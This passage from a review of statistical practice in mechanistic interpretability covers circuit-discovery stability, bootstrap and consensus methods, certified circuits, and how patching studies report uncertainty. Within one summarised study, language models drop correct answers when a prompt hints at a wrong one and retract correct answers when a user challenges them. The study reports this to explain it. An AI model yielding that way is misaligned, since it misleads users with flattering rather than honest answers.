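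To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the full network and remove one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier still certifies the result. For comparison, they run the same search but check each removal on sampled inputs. They repeat both searches on 100 batches from each of four image datasets.

| Dataset | Sampling: time | Sampling: components | Sampling: circuits that hold over the region | Proof: time | Proof: components |
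|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.2 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.1 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 |

The proven circuits hold over the region in every case, as the proofs guarantee. They are only slightly larger than the circuits found with sampled inputs, but finding one took between 3 and 50 minutes in networks far smaller than GPT-2 small. Most of the circuits found with sampled inputs failed somewhere in the region, even though they had matched the network on every input tested. An average over samples gives little information about the worst case in the region.

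Hadad and colleagues also proved agreement between circuits and the full model when the activations outside the circuit vary over a region, instead of being fixed at zero or at their average. Circuits found with fixed values agreed with the model throughout that region in 33% to 63% of cases.

The paper gives scale as the main limitation, since current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. Language is also harder to handle than images, because a slightly changed image is still a plausible image, but words are discrete and most points near a word's embedding don't correspond to any word. A proof also covers only the neighbourhoods of the chosen inputs, so sampling is still needed to estimate whether the circuit works on other inputs from the same population.

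Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, prove a different guarantee that does work with GPT-2 small. It concerns which components belong to the circuit when someone edits the dataset used to find it. They delete each prompt at random with a fixed probability, run the circuit-finding method on the remaining prompts, and repeat this many times. They certify a component as in the circuit if it appears in more than a chosen share of the resulting circuits, and as out if it is missing from more than that share. The method makes no decision about the rest.

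If each prompt is deleted with probability p, all r changed prompts are deleted in a share pʳ of the runs, and the changes have no effect on those runs. With p = 0.9 and 4 changed prompts, that share is 0.9⁴, or 66%. The changes can therefore affect at most 34% of the runs, so a component that appeared in 90% of them would still appear in at least 56%. With 5 changed prompts, that could fall to 49%, which is less than half, so the certificate covers at most 4.

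On IOI and Greater-Than, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones, with equal or higher accuracy. But in this example each run uses only a tenth of the prompts, and the guarantee covers at most four changed prompts. It therefore wouldn't cover a new sample from the same templates, which would change nearly all the prompts.

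## How much a circuit changes when the prompts are redrawn

The tests in the previous section take a circuit as given. But researchers find a circuit using a finite set of prompts, and a different set might lead to a different circuit.

### How a cut-off magnifies small errors

Most automated methods give each edge a score on each prompt pair, average the scores over the prompts, and keep the edges with the highest averages. The averages change a little from one dataset to the next, which can move edges near the cutoff into or out of the circuit.

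Suppose a researcher keeps the ten highest-scoring edges of a network. Nine have average effects of about 1 logit, so they are almost certain to be selected. The tenth will be either edge P, with a population mean effect of 0.105 logits, or edge Q, with 0.100. The difference between the two effects has a standard deviation of 0.10 across prompts. With 100 prompts, its standard error is 0.01, twice the true difference, so P ranks above Q in only 69% of datasets. Two researchers with separate datasets of 100 prompts would report different circuits 43% of the time, even though they agree closely on every edge's effect. Each would need about 1,540 prompts for P to rank above Q in 97.5% of datasets.

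The Jaccard index of two circuits is the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. When the two researchers disagree, their circuits share 9 edges out of 11, an index of 0.82. For two circuits of k edges each that share m, the index is m/(2k − m), which is lower than the shared fraction m/k when the circuits partly overlap. Circuits with an index of 0.8 share 89% of their edges, and circuits with an index of 0.33 share half.

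The index is especially sensitive in small circuits. In a circuit of seven edges, replacing one lowers the index to 6/8, or 0.75. The index also treats a swap between P and Q the same as a swap between two of the strong edges. One alternative is to weight each edge by its effect, then divide the total weight of the shared edges by the total weight of all edges in either circuit. Here that gives 9/9.205, or 0.98, which better reflects how little has changed.

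### Resampling prompts and rerunning discovery

To measure this instability, a researcher can apply the bootstrap to the entire search for a circuit:

1. Draw n prompt pairs with replacement from the n in the dataset.
2. Rerun the whole discovery method on them, including scoring, averaging and the cut-off.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 to get, say, 100 circuits.
4. Compute the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits (4,950 pairs for 100 circuits) and average them.
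5. Measure how faithfully each circuit reproduces the full model, and report the average and the spread.

If the method averages per-prompt scores, step 2 can reuse saved scores without running the network again. For GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges and 1,000 prompts, this means saving about 32 million numbers. Step 5 requires new runs because each circuit is different. If prompts share templates, step 1 should draw whole templates.

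Méloux and colleagues, who measured the variation of edge effects described earlier, also ran this procedure with 100 resamples on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B (a larger model from Meta) and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement. They found circuits with EAP-IG, a version of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and the clean input. They repeated the procedure with newly generated datasets and with paraphrased prompts. They measured faithfulness by circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

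| Task | Model | Jaccard, bootstrap | Jaccard, fresh datasets | Jaccard, paraphrases | Error, bootstrap | Error, fresh datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| IOI | Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| IOI | Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
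| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Agreement | Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Agreement | Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The mean Jaccard index was 0.561 under the bootstrap, 0.790 for fresh datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. The paraphrase figure covers only five of the eight combinations, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. On those five, the means are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, so the gap between the bootstrap and the other two is wider than in the first set of means.

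The perfect score for GPT-2 small on agreement is suspicious. Méloux and colleagues also report a KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) of exactly zero between that circuit and the model. If the outputs were identical, the circuit error would be zero, but it is 8%. Excluding GPT-2 small on agreement, the bootstrap mean is 0.50.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report the mean pairwise Jaccard index and the coefficient of variation of the circuit error under bootstrap resampling. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, and they call for wider discussion of this threshold. In their own bootstrap results, only the suspicious combination meets it. A fixed threshold is also harder for small circuits to meet. If every pair of resamples differs by one replaced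 edge, a circuit of 20 edges scores 0.90 and a circuit of seven scores 0.75.

### Why the bootstrap looks worst

Surprisingly, the bootstrap gives less overlap than entirely new data. Méloux and colleagues take the bootstrap result as evidence that circuits depend heavily on which prompts happen to be in the dataset, and the other two results as evidence that the general mechanism is more robust. But new datasets also contain different prompts, so sensitivity to the sample should affect them too.

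Resamples contain less information than fresh datasets of the same size, but this doesn't by itself make two resamples disagree more than two fresh datasets would. The chance that a particular prompt is missing from a resample is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37%, so a resample holds only about 63% of the distinct prompts. As an estimate of the population mean, the resampled average is about as precise as an average over n/2 independent prompts. However, two resamples share the error of the original sample, and that error cancels when the researcher compares them. The difference between their averages has a variance of about 2σ²/n, the same as for two fresh datasets of n prompts.

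The cut-off matters more. An edge's scores on fresh datasets scatter around its true score, but its scores on resamples scatter around its score in the original sample, which may be closer to the cut-off. The next table gives the probability that an edge is in one circuit but not the other, assuming normally distributed errors and a fixed cut-off.

| Distance of the edge's true score from the cut-off | Two fresh datasets disagree | Two resamples disagree |
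|---|---|---|
| 0 standard errors | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 27% | 25% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 2.9% |

The bootstrap makes an edge right at the cut-off look more stable than it is, and an edge two or three standard errors away look much less stable than it is. If the true scores are spread evenly around the cut-off, these errors balance out. If few true scores lie near the cut-off, the bootstrap overstates the instability. Top-k selection is hard for the bootstrap because its result, unlike an average, jumps when two scores cross.

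This effect could explain some of the gap between 0.56 and 0.79, but the circuit errors suggest another cause. For Llama on IOI, the error was 0.66 under the bootstrap and 0.15 with fresh datasets, and resampling is unlikely to have caused such a large difference. Méloux and colleagues also compared different settings of the discovery method on Llama-Instruct, apparently without resampling. Every variant that used ordinary patching had an error of 0.69 on IOI, 0.20 on Greater-Than and 0.75 or 0.76 on agreement. The bootstrap averages for that model are 0.69, 0.21 and 0.75, so resampling added almost nothing to the error.

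The bootstrap and fresh-data experiments therefore probably differed in more than how they drew prompts, for example in the source or size of the dataset, so the comparison between 0.561 and 0.790 is weak evidence about the bootstrap. The error was also already high on the original data, which weakens the claim by Méloux and colleagues that the high error shows circuits failing to generalise to small changes in the data.

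The circuits were also small. In the comparison of settings, EAP-IG with ordinary patching and summed scores kept 7 edges for IOI, 16 for Greater-Than and 25 for agreement. The IOI circuit disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts, so it would be a poor account of the behaviour even if every resample returned the same seven edges.

### More consistent scores

Part of the instability comes from noise in the scores, which a better scoring method can reduce. Wu and colleagues propose conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), which uses the same gradients as EAP-IG but weights them differently.

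EAP-IG and CEAP both move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps and compute a gradient at each step. EAP-IG averages these gradients and multiplies the average by the total change in the edge's activation. CEAP multiplies each gradient by the change in activation during that step, then adds up the results.

Suppose the activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 1, and from 0.9 to 1.0 in the second, where the gradient is 5. EAP-IG gives the edge a score of 3 × 1.0 = 3.0, using the mean gradient, and CEAP gives it 1 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.4. The EAP-IG score is more than twice as high because it applies the gradient of 5 to half of the change in activation, although only a tenth of the change happened in that step.

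Wu and colleagues prove that if the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always gives the largest absolute score to the branch whose patching changes the output most. EAP-IG's scores lack this property. A transformer's residual stream is a simple sum of branches but the whole network is not, so the proof supports the method without guaranteeing a correct ranking in a real network.

For each task, they drew four subsets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, ran CEAP and EAP-IG on each subset, and compared each method's four circuits in all six pairings. They used GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B, and the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. CEAP's Jaccard index was higher than EAP-IG's or about the same, and its circuits were about as faithful, so the gain in stability did not come from consistently choosing irrelevant edges.

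The evidence favours CEAP, but six comparisons among four circuits give only a rough estimate of stability for any one setting. The subsets were drawn without replacement, so no prompt was repeated within a subset, and two subsets had about 100 prompts in common. The results therefore can't be compared directly with the bootstrap figures of Méloux and colleagues. CEAP keeps the cut-off, so edges with nearly equal true effects will still replace one another in the circuit.

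### Overlap compared with chance

A Jaccard index is hard to interpret unless we know how much two random circuits would overlap. If each circuit has k edges chosen at random from N, the expected index is approximately k/(2N − k). For circuits with 100 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, this is 0.0015, so even an index of 0.1 would be far above chance.

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) reports overlap as a multiple of this baseline. Its method alternates between pruning edges and training a small add-on to the model, to concentrate the behaviour in fewer edges. Senthil Kumar ran it with three random seeds on each of 32 task-model combinations.

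| Task | Jaccard index | Multiple of chance | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.53 | 205 | 0.93 |
| Agreement | 0.68 | 59 | 0.89 |
| Induction | 0.83 | 243 | 0.95 |
| Docstring | 0.76 | 45 | 0.94 |

Containment is the share of the smaller circuit's edges that also appear in the larger one. On IOI, containment was typically 93%, but the Jaccard index was only 0.53, mostly because the larger circuit was roughly 1.7 times the size of the smaller. A low Jaccard index can mean that two runs found different edges or that one run stopped pruning earlier, and containment helps tell these apart.

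The three seeds shared the same prompts, so these figures describe variation in training rather than in sampling. The baseline also applies to redrawn prompts. The Greater-Than circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in Llama-Instruct had a mean index of 0.33. For circuits of about 16 edges in the 8,993-edge graph that Senthil Kumar uses for this model, chance overlap is about 0.0009, so 0.33 is roughly 370 times chance. Even in this least stable case, the discovery method finds something consistent. But almost any sparse circuit gives a very large multiple of chance, so the multiple can't show that a circuit is stable enough to publish.

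In large circuits, the baseline instead makes a high index less impressive, because large random sets also overlap a lot. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) tested their company's software on six models and two tasks, and found Jaccard indices of 0.80 to 0.92. Their circuits kept 70% of the model's components, for example 371 of 528 in Llama-3.2-1B. Two random sets of that size would have an index of about 0.54 (0.7/1.3).

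One way to correct for this is to compute (J − J₀)/(1 − J₀), where J is the observed index and J₀ the chance value. The result is 0 for chance overlap and 1 for identical circuits. This correction lowers the range from 0.80–0.92 to 0.57–0.82. Seth and colleagues used only three data resamples, which give three pairs of circuits, and they acknowledge this as a limitation.

Llama-3.2-1B on IOI had an index of 0.83 in this study and 0.39 in the bootstrap experiment of Méloux and colleagues. The two numbers do not conflict, because this study compares hundreds of components and the bootstrap experiment probably compares a handful of edges. A stability figure needs to be reported with the size of the circuit, the size of the graph and the number of prompts.

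### Different edges for the same computation

Low overlap might also reflect redundancy in the network, since a method may pick either of two edges that do the same job.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found evidence for this in a copying task, where the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and should continue with "D". They used ACDC, which goes through the network's edges and removes those whose patching barely changes the output. They divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, added a control set that mixed frequencies, and drew three sets of prompts for each of the five conditions. Running ACDC on each set in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits.

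Circuits from different bands had different edges, but so did circuits from repeated draws within one band. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that edges specific to one band also helped on the others. The edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Swapping internal activations between bands also gave the results expected if the computation were the same. They conclude that discovery methods sample from a set of interchangeable circuits. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement also suggested this.

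These results make a low Jaccard index weaker evidence that an explanation is unreliable, at least for a simple copying task. They don't show that the circuits that disagreed with the model on two thirds of prompts are reliable, since a circuit has to reproduce the behaviour to count as an equally good alternative.

More prompts reduce sampling error but not non-identifiability, so a researcher can tell which one makes the circuits differ by repeating the procedure with a larger sample. If the true scores are spread evenly near the cut-off, the number of edges in doubt there is proportional to the standard error of their scores, so four times as many prompts should halve the number of edges that differ. Going from an index of 0.56, where 28% of each circuit's edges differ, to 0.8, where 11% do, would take about 6.4 times as many prompts. If the index hardly rises with the larger sample, the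 remaining variation probably comes from ties or redundant edges. The right test is then whether each circuit works on prompts not used to find it, as in the transfer tests of Bayat Makou and colleagues.

### Selecting edges with consistent scores

Resampling can improve a circuit as well as measure its stability. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2025 competition entry by Nikankin and colleagues that used bootstrapping to select more faithful edges. A simple version of the idea works like this:

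1. Save every edge's score on every prompt.
2. Resample the prompts, for example 1,000 times, and recompute each edge's average score.
3. Discard an edge if its average is positive in some resamples and negative in others, beyond a small tolerance such as 2.5% of resamples.
4. Rank the remaining edges by their average over the original prompts and apply the usual cut-off.

With 100 prompts, step 3 removes edges with a CV above about 5, because their averages are less than 1.96 standard errors from zero. This filter helps most in large circuits, where the lower cut-off would otherwise let in edges whose scores are mostly noise. The filter still keeps about 5% of the edges that have no true effect, which would be about 1,600 edges if none of GPT-2 small's edges mattered, so the ranking in step 4 is still necessary.

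The filter can't separate P from Q, because it tests whether an average is reliably different from zero, not whether it is reliably above the cut-off. If each has a standard deviation of 0.10 across prompts, both averages are about ten standard errors from zero, so both pass.

### Keeping the edges that recur

Consensus methods address the cut-off directly by counting how often each edge enters the circuit. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, does this for attribution graphs, which trace how one prompt's answer depends on features (patterns that a separate small network learned to extract from the model's activations). The procedure has four steps:

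1. Compute the graph once.
2. Prune it under several settings of the cut-offs for nodes and edges.
3. Give each edge a score equal to the share of settings under which it survives.
4. Call edges with a score of 1 the core, edges from 0.5 up to 1 contingent, and the rest noise.

If the settings are nested, so that a stricter one always keeps a subset of the edges a looser one keeps, the edges common to all settings are just the strictest circuit, and the other settings add nothing. Parekh avoids this by pairing a strict node cut-off with a loose edge cut-off, and vice versa. Across nine such settings, the mean Jaccard index between circuits was 0.33 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B, even though every circuit came from the same graph and the same prompt.

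The core was about 40 times smaller than the set of edges that survived at least one setting. On 20 prompts, Parekh patched in the core's features from a prompt with a different answer. This moved the output towards the other answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random features and 34.2 for all the features that survived at least one setting. The best single setting for each prompt did better than the core on 44 of 50 Gemma prompts, but a researcher wouldn't know in advance which setting that was.

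CIRCUS measures how much a circuit depends on the analyst's settings, and it does not redraw prompts. To measure the effect of prompt sampling, a researcher can instead rerun the analysis on resampled datasets and count how often each edge enters the circuit. This is closer to stability selection (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2010), the method Parekh adapted, which reruns a selection procedure on random subsets of the data. Stability selection limits false discoveries under certain assumptions. Parekh notes that CIRCUS has no such guarantee, because its settings are chosen rather than random.

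With resampled prompts, requiring an edge to appear in every circuit is too strict. If the resamples were independent, an edge that appears in 95% of circuits would appear in all of 100 resamples only 0.6% of the time, and the core set of edges would keep shrinking as the researcher added resamples. Requiring a fixed share, such as 80% or 90%, avoids this, though few edges might remain. When Méloux and colleagues varied the resampling and the method's settings together for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, 464 edges appeared in at least one of 330 circuits, 94 appeared in at least 30% of them, and only a handful appeared in more than 80%.

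Consensus can also remove edges that matter. If edges P and Q do the same job and each appears in about half the circuits, an 80% threshold drops both, and the remaining circuit may no longer do the task. The researcher therefore has to measure the consensus circuit's faithfulness on new prompts. In the copying task, the shared core passed such a check. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that most runs select.

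The certification method of Anani and colleagues, from the previous section, can leave edges undecided. In the example with P and Q, deleting 90% of the 100 prompts would leave about 10 for each run. P would then beat Q in only about 56% of runs, so with a strict enough threshold the method would make no decision about either edge, which is sensible when the two are this close.

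## What published patching studies report

Nobody appears to have counted how many patching studies report a confidence interval or a statistical test. Méloux and colleagues write that circuit-discovery results rarely come with uncertainty estimates or stability analyses. They cite a 2023 paper by Räuker and colleagues for a similar point, so the claim is an informed judgement rather than a measured rate.

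### An audit of ten papers

The closest thing to a count covers a different kind of omission. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers from 2023 and 2024, including the IOI study by Wang and colleagues and the paper by Conmy and colleagues that introduced ACDC. They looked for identification assumptions, the conditions an experiment must meet to support a causal claim. For activation patching they name three: the patched components account for all the causal pathways, the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit, and the score measures the behaviour of interest.

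| Question about each paper | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it set out its identification assumptions? | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Does it run a test that could prove its claim wrong? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Does a score such as faithfulness stand in for the assumptions? | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Lin and Liu did not record whether papers reported error bars, sample sizes or corrections for multiple tests, so their audit can't show how often patching studies report uncertainty. They propose that papers disclose their assumptions and test at least one, but a paper could do both without reporting any uncertainty intervals.

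Lin and Liu's audit is weak evidence about the field as a whole. They picked the ten papers by hand, one person coded them, and they say that the counts do not estimate prevalence. They describe Wang and colleagues as patching 10 attention heads, although the IOI circuit has 26. In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers and found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of them. But the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which don't show whether a paper has such a section. They agreed on how much each paper disclosed in only 57% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.26.

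### Eight experiments from six studies

The next table compares what researchers reported for eight experiments. One is from Zhang and Nanda's 2023 methods study, and the other seven are from five studies published in 2026. Earlier sections mention four of those five. The fifth, *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka et al., 2026), tests whether the heads that most resemble human brain recordings are also the ones a model needs to complete patterns such as AAABAAA. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues ranked heads in several ways, including by patching effect, and then removed them in rank order.

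The six studies are a convenience sample of papers that describe their procedures in enough detail to compare. This selection probably favours careful work, so the tally is not an estimate of how common any practice is.

| Experiment | Prompts | Interval or test | Variation covered | Correction for many tests | Separate discovery and confirmation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Nanda, IOI heads | 500 | Threshold of two standard deviations | Between heads | None | No |
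| Gupta and colleagues, head patching | 151 to 156 changed answers per model | Comparison with random heads | Choice of random heads | None | Mostly |
| Gupta and colleagues, attention swap | 54 and 57 | Bootstrap 95% interval | Between prompts | None, but pass rules set in advance | Yes |
| Marín, single-layer patching | Up to 300 | Standard deviation | Between prompts, but not the error of the mean | None | No layer selected |
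| Wessel, ranking heads | 200 pairs | Sign-flip test | Between prompt pairs | Maximum over all heads | This is the discovery step |
| Wessel, patching the chosen heads | 200 per rule | None | None | None | Yes |
| Pinier and colleagues, removing ranked heads | 200 | Bootstrap 95% interval | Between models | None | Different question format, possibly the same items |
| Zhang, Zheng and Wang, corrected attribution patching | 100 groups | Bootstrap interval | Between prompt groups | All 360 comparisons | Yes |

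Three of the eight experiments report an interval or test that accounts for the error from sampling prompts, and two correct for the number of tests. Practice also varies within studies. Wessel used a careful test to choose heads but reported the accuracy after patching them without intervals.

Some intervals measure variation across models. Pinier and colleagues found that removing the heads with the largest patching effects reduced accuracy by up to 43 percentage points more than removing random heads. For the heads that most resembled brain recordings, the largest extra loss was 13 points. Their intervals come from resampling the 17 models tested, so they estimate how much the average would change with other models, not with other prompts. A single model's accuracy of 71.5% on 200 questions has an interval of about ±6 points, and if the models all saw the same questions, averaging over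 models would not remove that error.

### A study with good practice

Gupta and colleagues studied why models abandon correct answers when the prompt hints at a wrong one. They list 18 main tests in one table, with the models, control, sample size, kind of uncertainty and outcome for each. They mark seven of the tests as point estimates without an interval.

They also set pass/fail rules before running some of the tests. One experiment compared two versions of a model, from before and after its final stage of reinforcement learning. The later version was more easily swayed by hints. Running each version with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers moved its response to hints 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level, and the bootstrap intervals all excluded zero. The rule also required this effect to be more than twice as large as the strongest effect from random sets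 of layers. In one of the two model families the result failed, because some of these sets included a layer with an important head and moved the response 63% to 74% of the way.

For each family, Gupta and colleagues then drew 20 new random sets that avoided the important layers, and none of them moved as much as 30%. They report the failure and that they designed this second comparison after seeing it. Because of this, and because they used the same items, the comparison is weaker evidence than a pass under the original rule would have been.

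The study also gives an example of how shared content across prompts affects a p-value. Gupta and colleagues placed eight generic dialogue turns before each question, labelled as chat turns in one version and written as plain text in another. In Llama-3.1-8B, the hint changed the model's answer on 19 of 41 items (46%) with the labelled version and on none with the plain one. If the labels made no difference, each of the 19 items would be equally likely to go either way, so the p-value is 2 × (1/2)¹⁹, or 0.000004.

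The 41 items come from only 11 questions. Counting each question once raises the p-value about 500-fold, to 0.002, which is what ten questions with effects all in the same direction would give. For Gemma-2-2B, the p-value rises from 0.016 to 0.03. Both results stay significant, but a weaker one would not have. Gupta and colleagues note that most of their other item-level tests do not account for items that share a question.

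The paper's main result on head patching is clear even without confidence intervals. The eight selected heads reversed at least 69% of the changed answers in each model, while random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. With about 150 changed answers per model, the uncertainty on the 69% is about ±7 points. Intervals matter more for the smaller comparisons. In Gemma-2-9B, when each of four kinds of hint was left out of the selection in turn, the selected heads reversed between 60% and 75% of the changes caused by the omitted hint. Each rate comes from 32 to 40 changed answers and is uncertain by about ±15 points, so the four rates are not distinguishable.

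The same applies to one of the results that missed a target. Gupta and colleagues set a target of reversing 50% of the retractions a model makes when the user challenges a correct answer. In Llama the patch reversed 44% of 165 retractions, which they count as a miss. The interval runs from about 36% to 52%, so the true rate could be above or below the target.

### When a standard deviation replaces a standard error

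In Marín's study, missing uncertainty estimates affect a conclusion. Marín wrote 300 queries, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and ran the models on each query with each answer. One layer at a time, Marín replaced the residual stream in the incorrect run with its value from the correct run and measured how much of the correct answer's logit this recovered, where 1 is full recovery.

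In Mistral 7B, the average recovery was 0.32, with a standard deviation of 0.96, on "deep-constraint" queries, where a superficial cue favours the wrong answer. Marín argues that the effect does not support a localized site because the standard deviation is so large. But the standard deviation measures the spread between individual queries, not the uncertainty of the average.

Marín does not state how many queries went into this average. The dataset has 182 deep-constraint queries. If Marín used all of them and they are independent, the standard error is 0.96/√182, or 0.07, and the 95% interval runs from 0.18 to 0.46. Even with 35 independent queries, the interval would exclude zero. So there is probably a small positive effect on average.

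The queries may not be independent, however. They fall into six kinds, such as drug interactions and rules about retirement portfolios, with about 30 queries in each if they are evenly spread. If differences between the kinds account for 15% of the variance, the standard error more than doubles and the interval just reaches zero. The comparison with the control queries is also less certain than the effect itself. Average recovery on the 66 control queries, where both cues favour the right answer, was 0.07 ± 1.00, so the difference between the two groups is 0.25, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.53.

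Marín's broader conclusion, that no single layer is responsible, doesn't depend only on the standard deviation. In Mistral, average recovery was similar in the middle layers (0.21) and the late layers (0.16), so the effect is not concentrated in one place. But Marín reports a null result for both models, and standard errors would have shown that the two results differ. In LLaMA-2 13B, the averages were −0.01 and −0.05 in the same layer groups. With 300 queries, their intervals are about ±0.11, which rules out all but a very small average recovery. Mistral more likely has a weak effect spread over many layers, as Marín's own hypothesis of distributed processing would predict.

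The large spread may partly come from averaging a separate ratio for each query, which a ratio of averages would have avoided.

### Claims of "no difference" need intervals most

In Wessel's experiments, patching raised Gemma 2-2B's accuracy on prompts without examples from 1% to 56%. The 56% is uncertain by about ±7 points, which is small compared with the increase, so readers don't need an interval to conclude that the patch worked.

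Wessel also claims that in Llama 3.1-8B, patching from a donor with different words is "indistinguishable" from patching from a matched donor. On prompts without examples, accuracy was 38.5% with the different-word donor and 35.5% with the matched donor. If the two conditions are treated as independent samples, the 3-point difference has an interval of about ±9.5 points, so the matched donor could be anywhere from about 6 points better to 12 points worse. The conditions probably share prompts, so per-prompt results might give a narrower interval.

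Comparisons of ratios are even more uncertain. On prompts with one example, the donor with different words achieved 69% of the matched donor's gain in Gemma and 52% in Qwen 3-4B. Again assuming independent samples, the intervals are roughly 54% to 85% for Gemma and 38% to 67% for Qwen. Both models differ from Llama, but the interval for the difference between Gemma and Qwen includes zero, so the data don't show that these two differ from each other.

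Wessel considers uncertainty elsewhere. Two experiments on different sets of 200 prompts found unpatched accuracies of 11.0% and 7.5%, and Wessel explains that sampling could produce a gap of this size. Wessel also gives bootstrap intervals when comparing head rankings. In Gemma, the ranking of one group of heads with one example in the prompt had an overlap of 0.72 with the ranking at ten examples (interval 0.65 to 0.75).

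### What the NeurIPS checklist asks

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires a checklist with every submission. In the 2025 version, researchers must state whether their paper reports properly defined error bars or other information about statistical significance. They can answer yes, no or not applicable, and a "no" is acceptable if justified.

The guidelines allow a "yes" if at least the experiments behind the main claims have error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests. Researchers should state what source of variation the bars capture, how they calculated the bars and any assumptions they made. They should also say whether a bar is a standard deviation or a standard error.

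These rules would improve many patching figures, but they leave several choices open:

- The examples of variation in the guidelines, such as the train/test split, the initialisation and the random drawing of a parameter, suit the training of a model. A patching study of one fixed model could show bars over random seeds for the noise and answer "yes" without covering the choice of prompts.
- The question doesn't cover the number of tests, so a researcher could report an uncorrected interval for each of 180 cells.
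- It has no minimum sample size and no rule about prompts that share a template.
- A separate question covers data splits and how researchers chose their settings. It could prompt a researcher to describe the discovery and confirmation prompts, but it doesn't require two sets.

Marín follows the guidelines by clearly stating that the ± is a standard deviation across queries, but then draws a conclusion that requires the standard error.

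### The case for leaving intervals out

Much patching work is exploratory. A researcher patches every attention head on a few dozen prompts to decide what to look at next, and a wrong lead wastes some time until a later experiment shows it was wrong. Computing confidence intervals at this stage could slow the work without changing what the researcher does next.

Sampling error is often not the largest error in a patching study. Zhang and Nanda studied three choices in patching: how to corrupt the prompt, how to score the output and whether to patch several layers together. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, adding random noise to the subject of a sentence produced a peak 2 to 5 times higher than replacing the subject with a similar one. A confidence interval over prompts would have been valid for either method, but would not have shown that the other gave a different result. On IOI, Zhang and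 Nanda concluded that finding the full circuit takes extensive manual inspection and a more precise form of patching. A researcher with limited time might reasonably use it to try a second method instead of tightening the estimate from the first.

Claims about only the prompts tested have no sampling error, so they don't need a confidence interval. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes research that describes an individual case from research that aims to generalize. Trott focuses on whether a finding in one model carries over to others, and notes in a footnote that the particular prompts could be another source of variation.

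Few papers limit themselves to description. Trott argues that interpretability research mostly aims at general claims. Lin and Liu classified ten abstracts, eight as making an implicit causal claim and two as making an explicit one. Readers who cite such a paper are unlikely to treat its heatmap as a provisional search for candidates.

Computing time is also a weak reason to leave intervals out of most patching studies, because calculating one from saved effects takes seconds. An interval helps readers judge whether a difference between two methods is real or comes from the small sample, although it doesn't remove a method's bias.

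Follow-up experiments can also catch a head that looked important by chance, because the researcher will test it again, but not one that looked unimportant by chance, because nobody will return to it. With ten prompt pairs and a standard deviation of 0.6 logits across pairs, the estimate for a head with a true average effect of 0.3 logits falls below 0.1 about 15% of the time. With 100 pairs, this happens less than 0.1% of the time. Including intervals in the exploratory map would at least show that the ten-pair result is unresolved.
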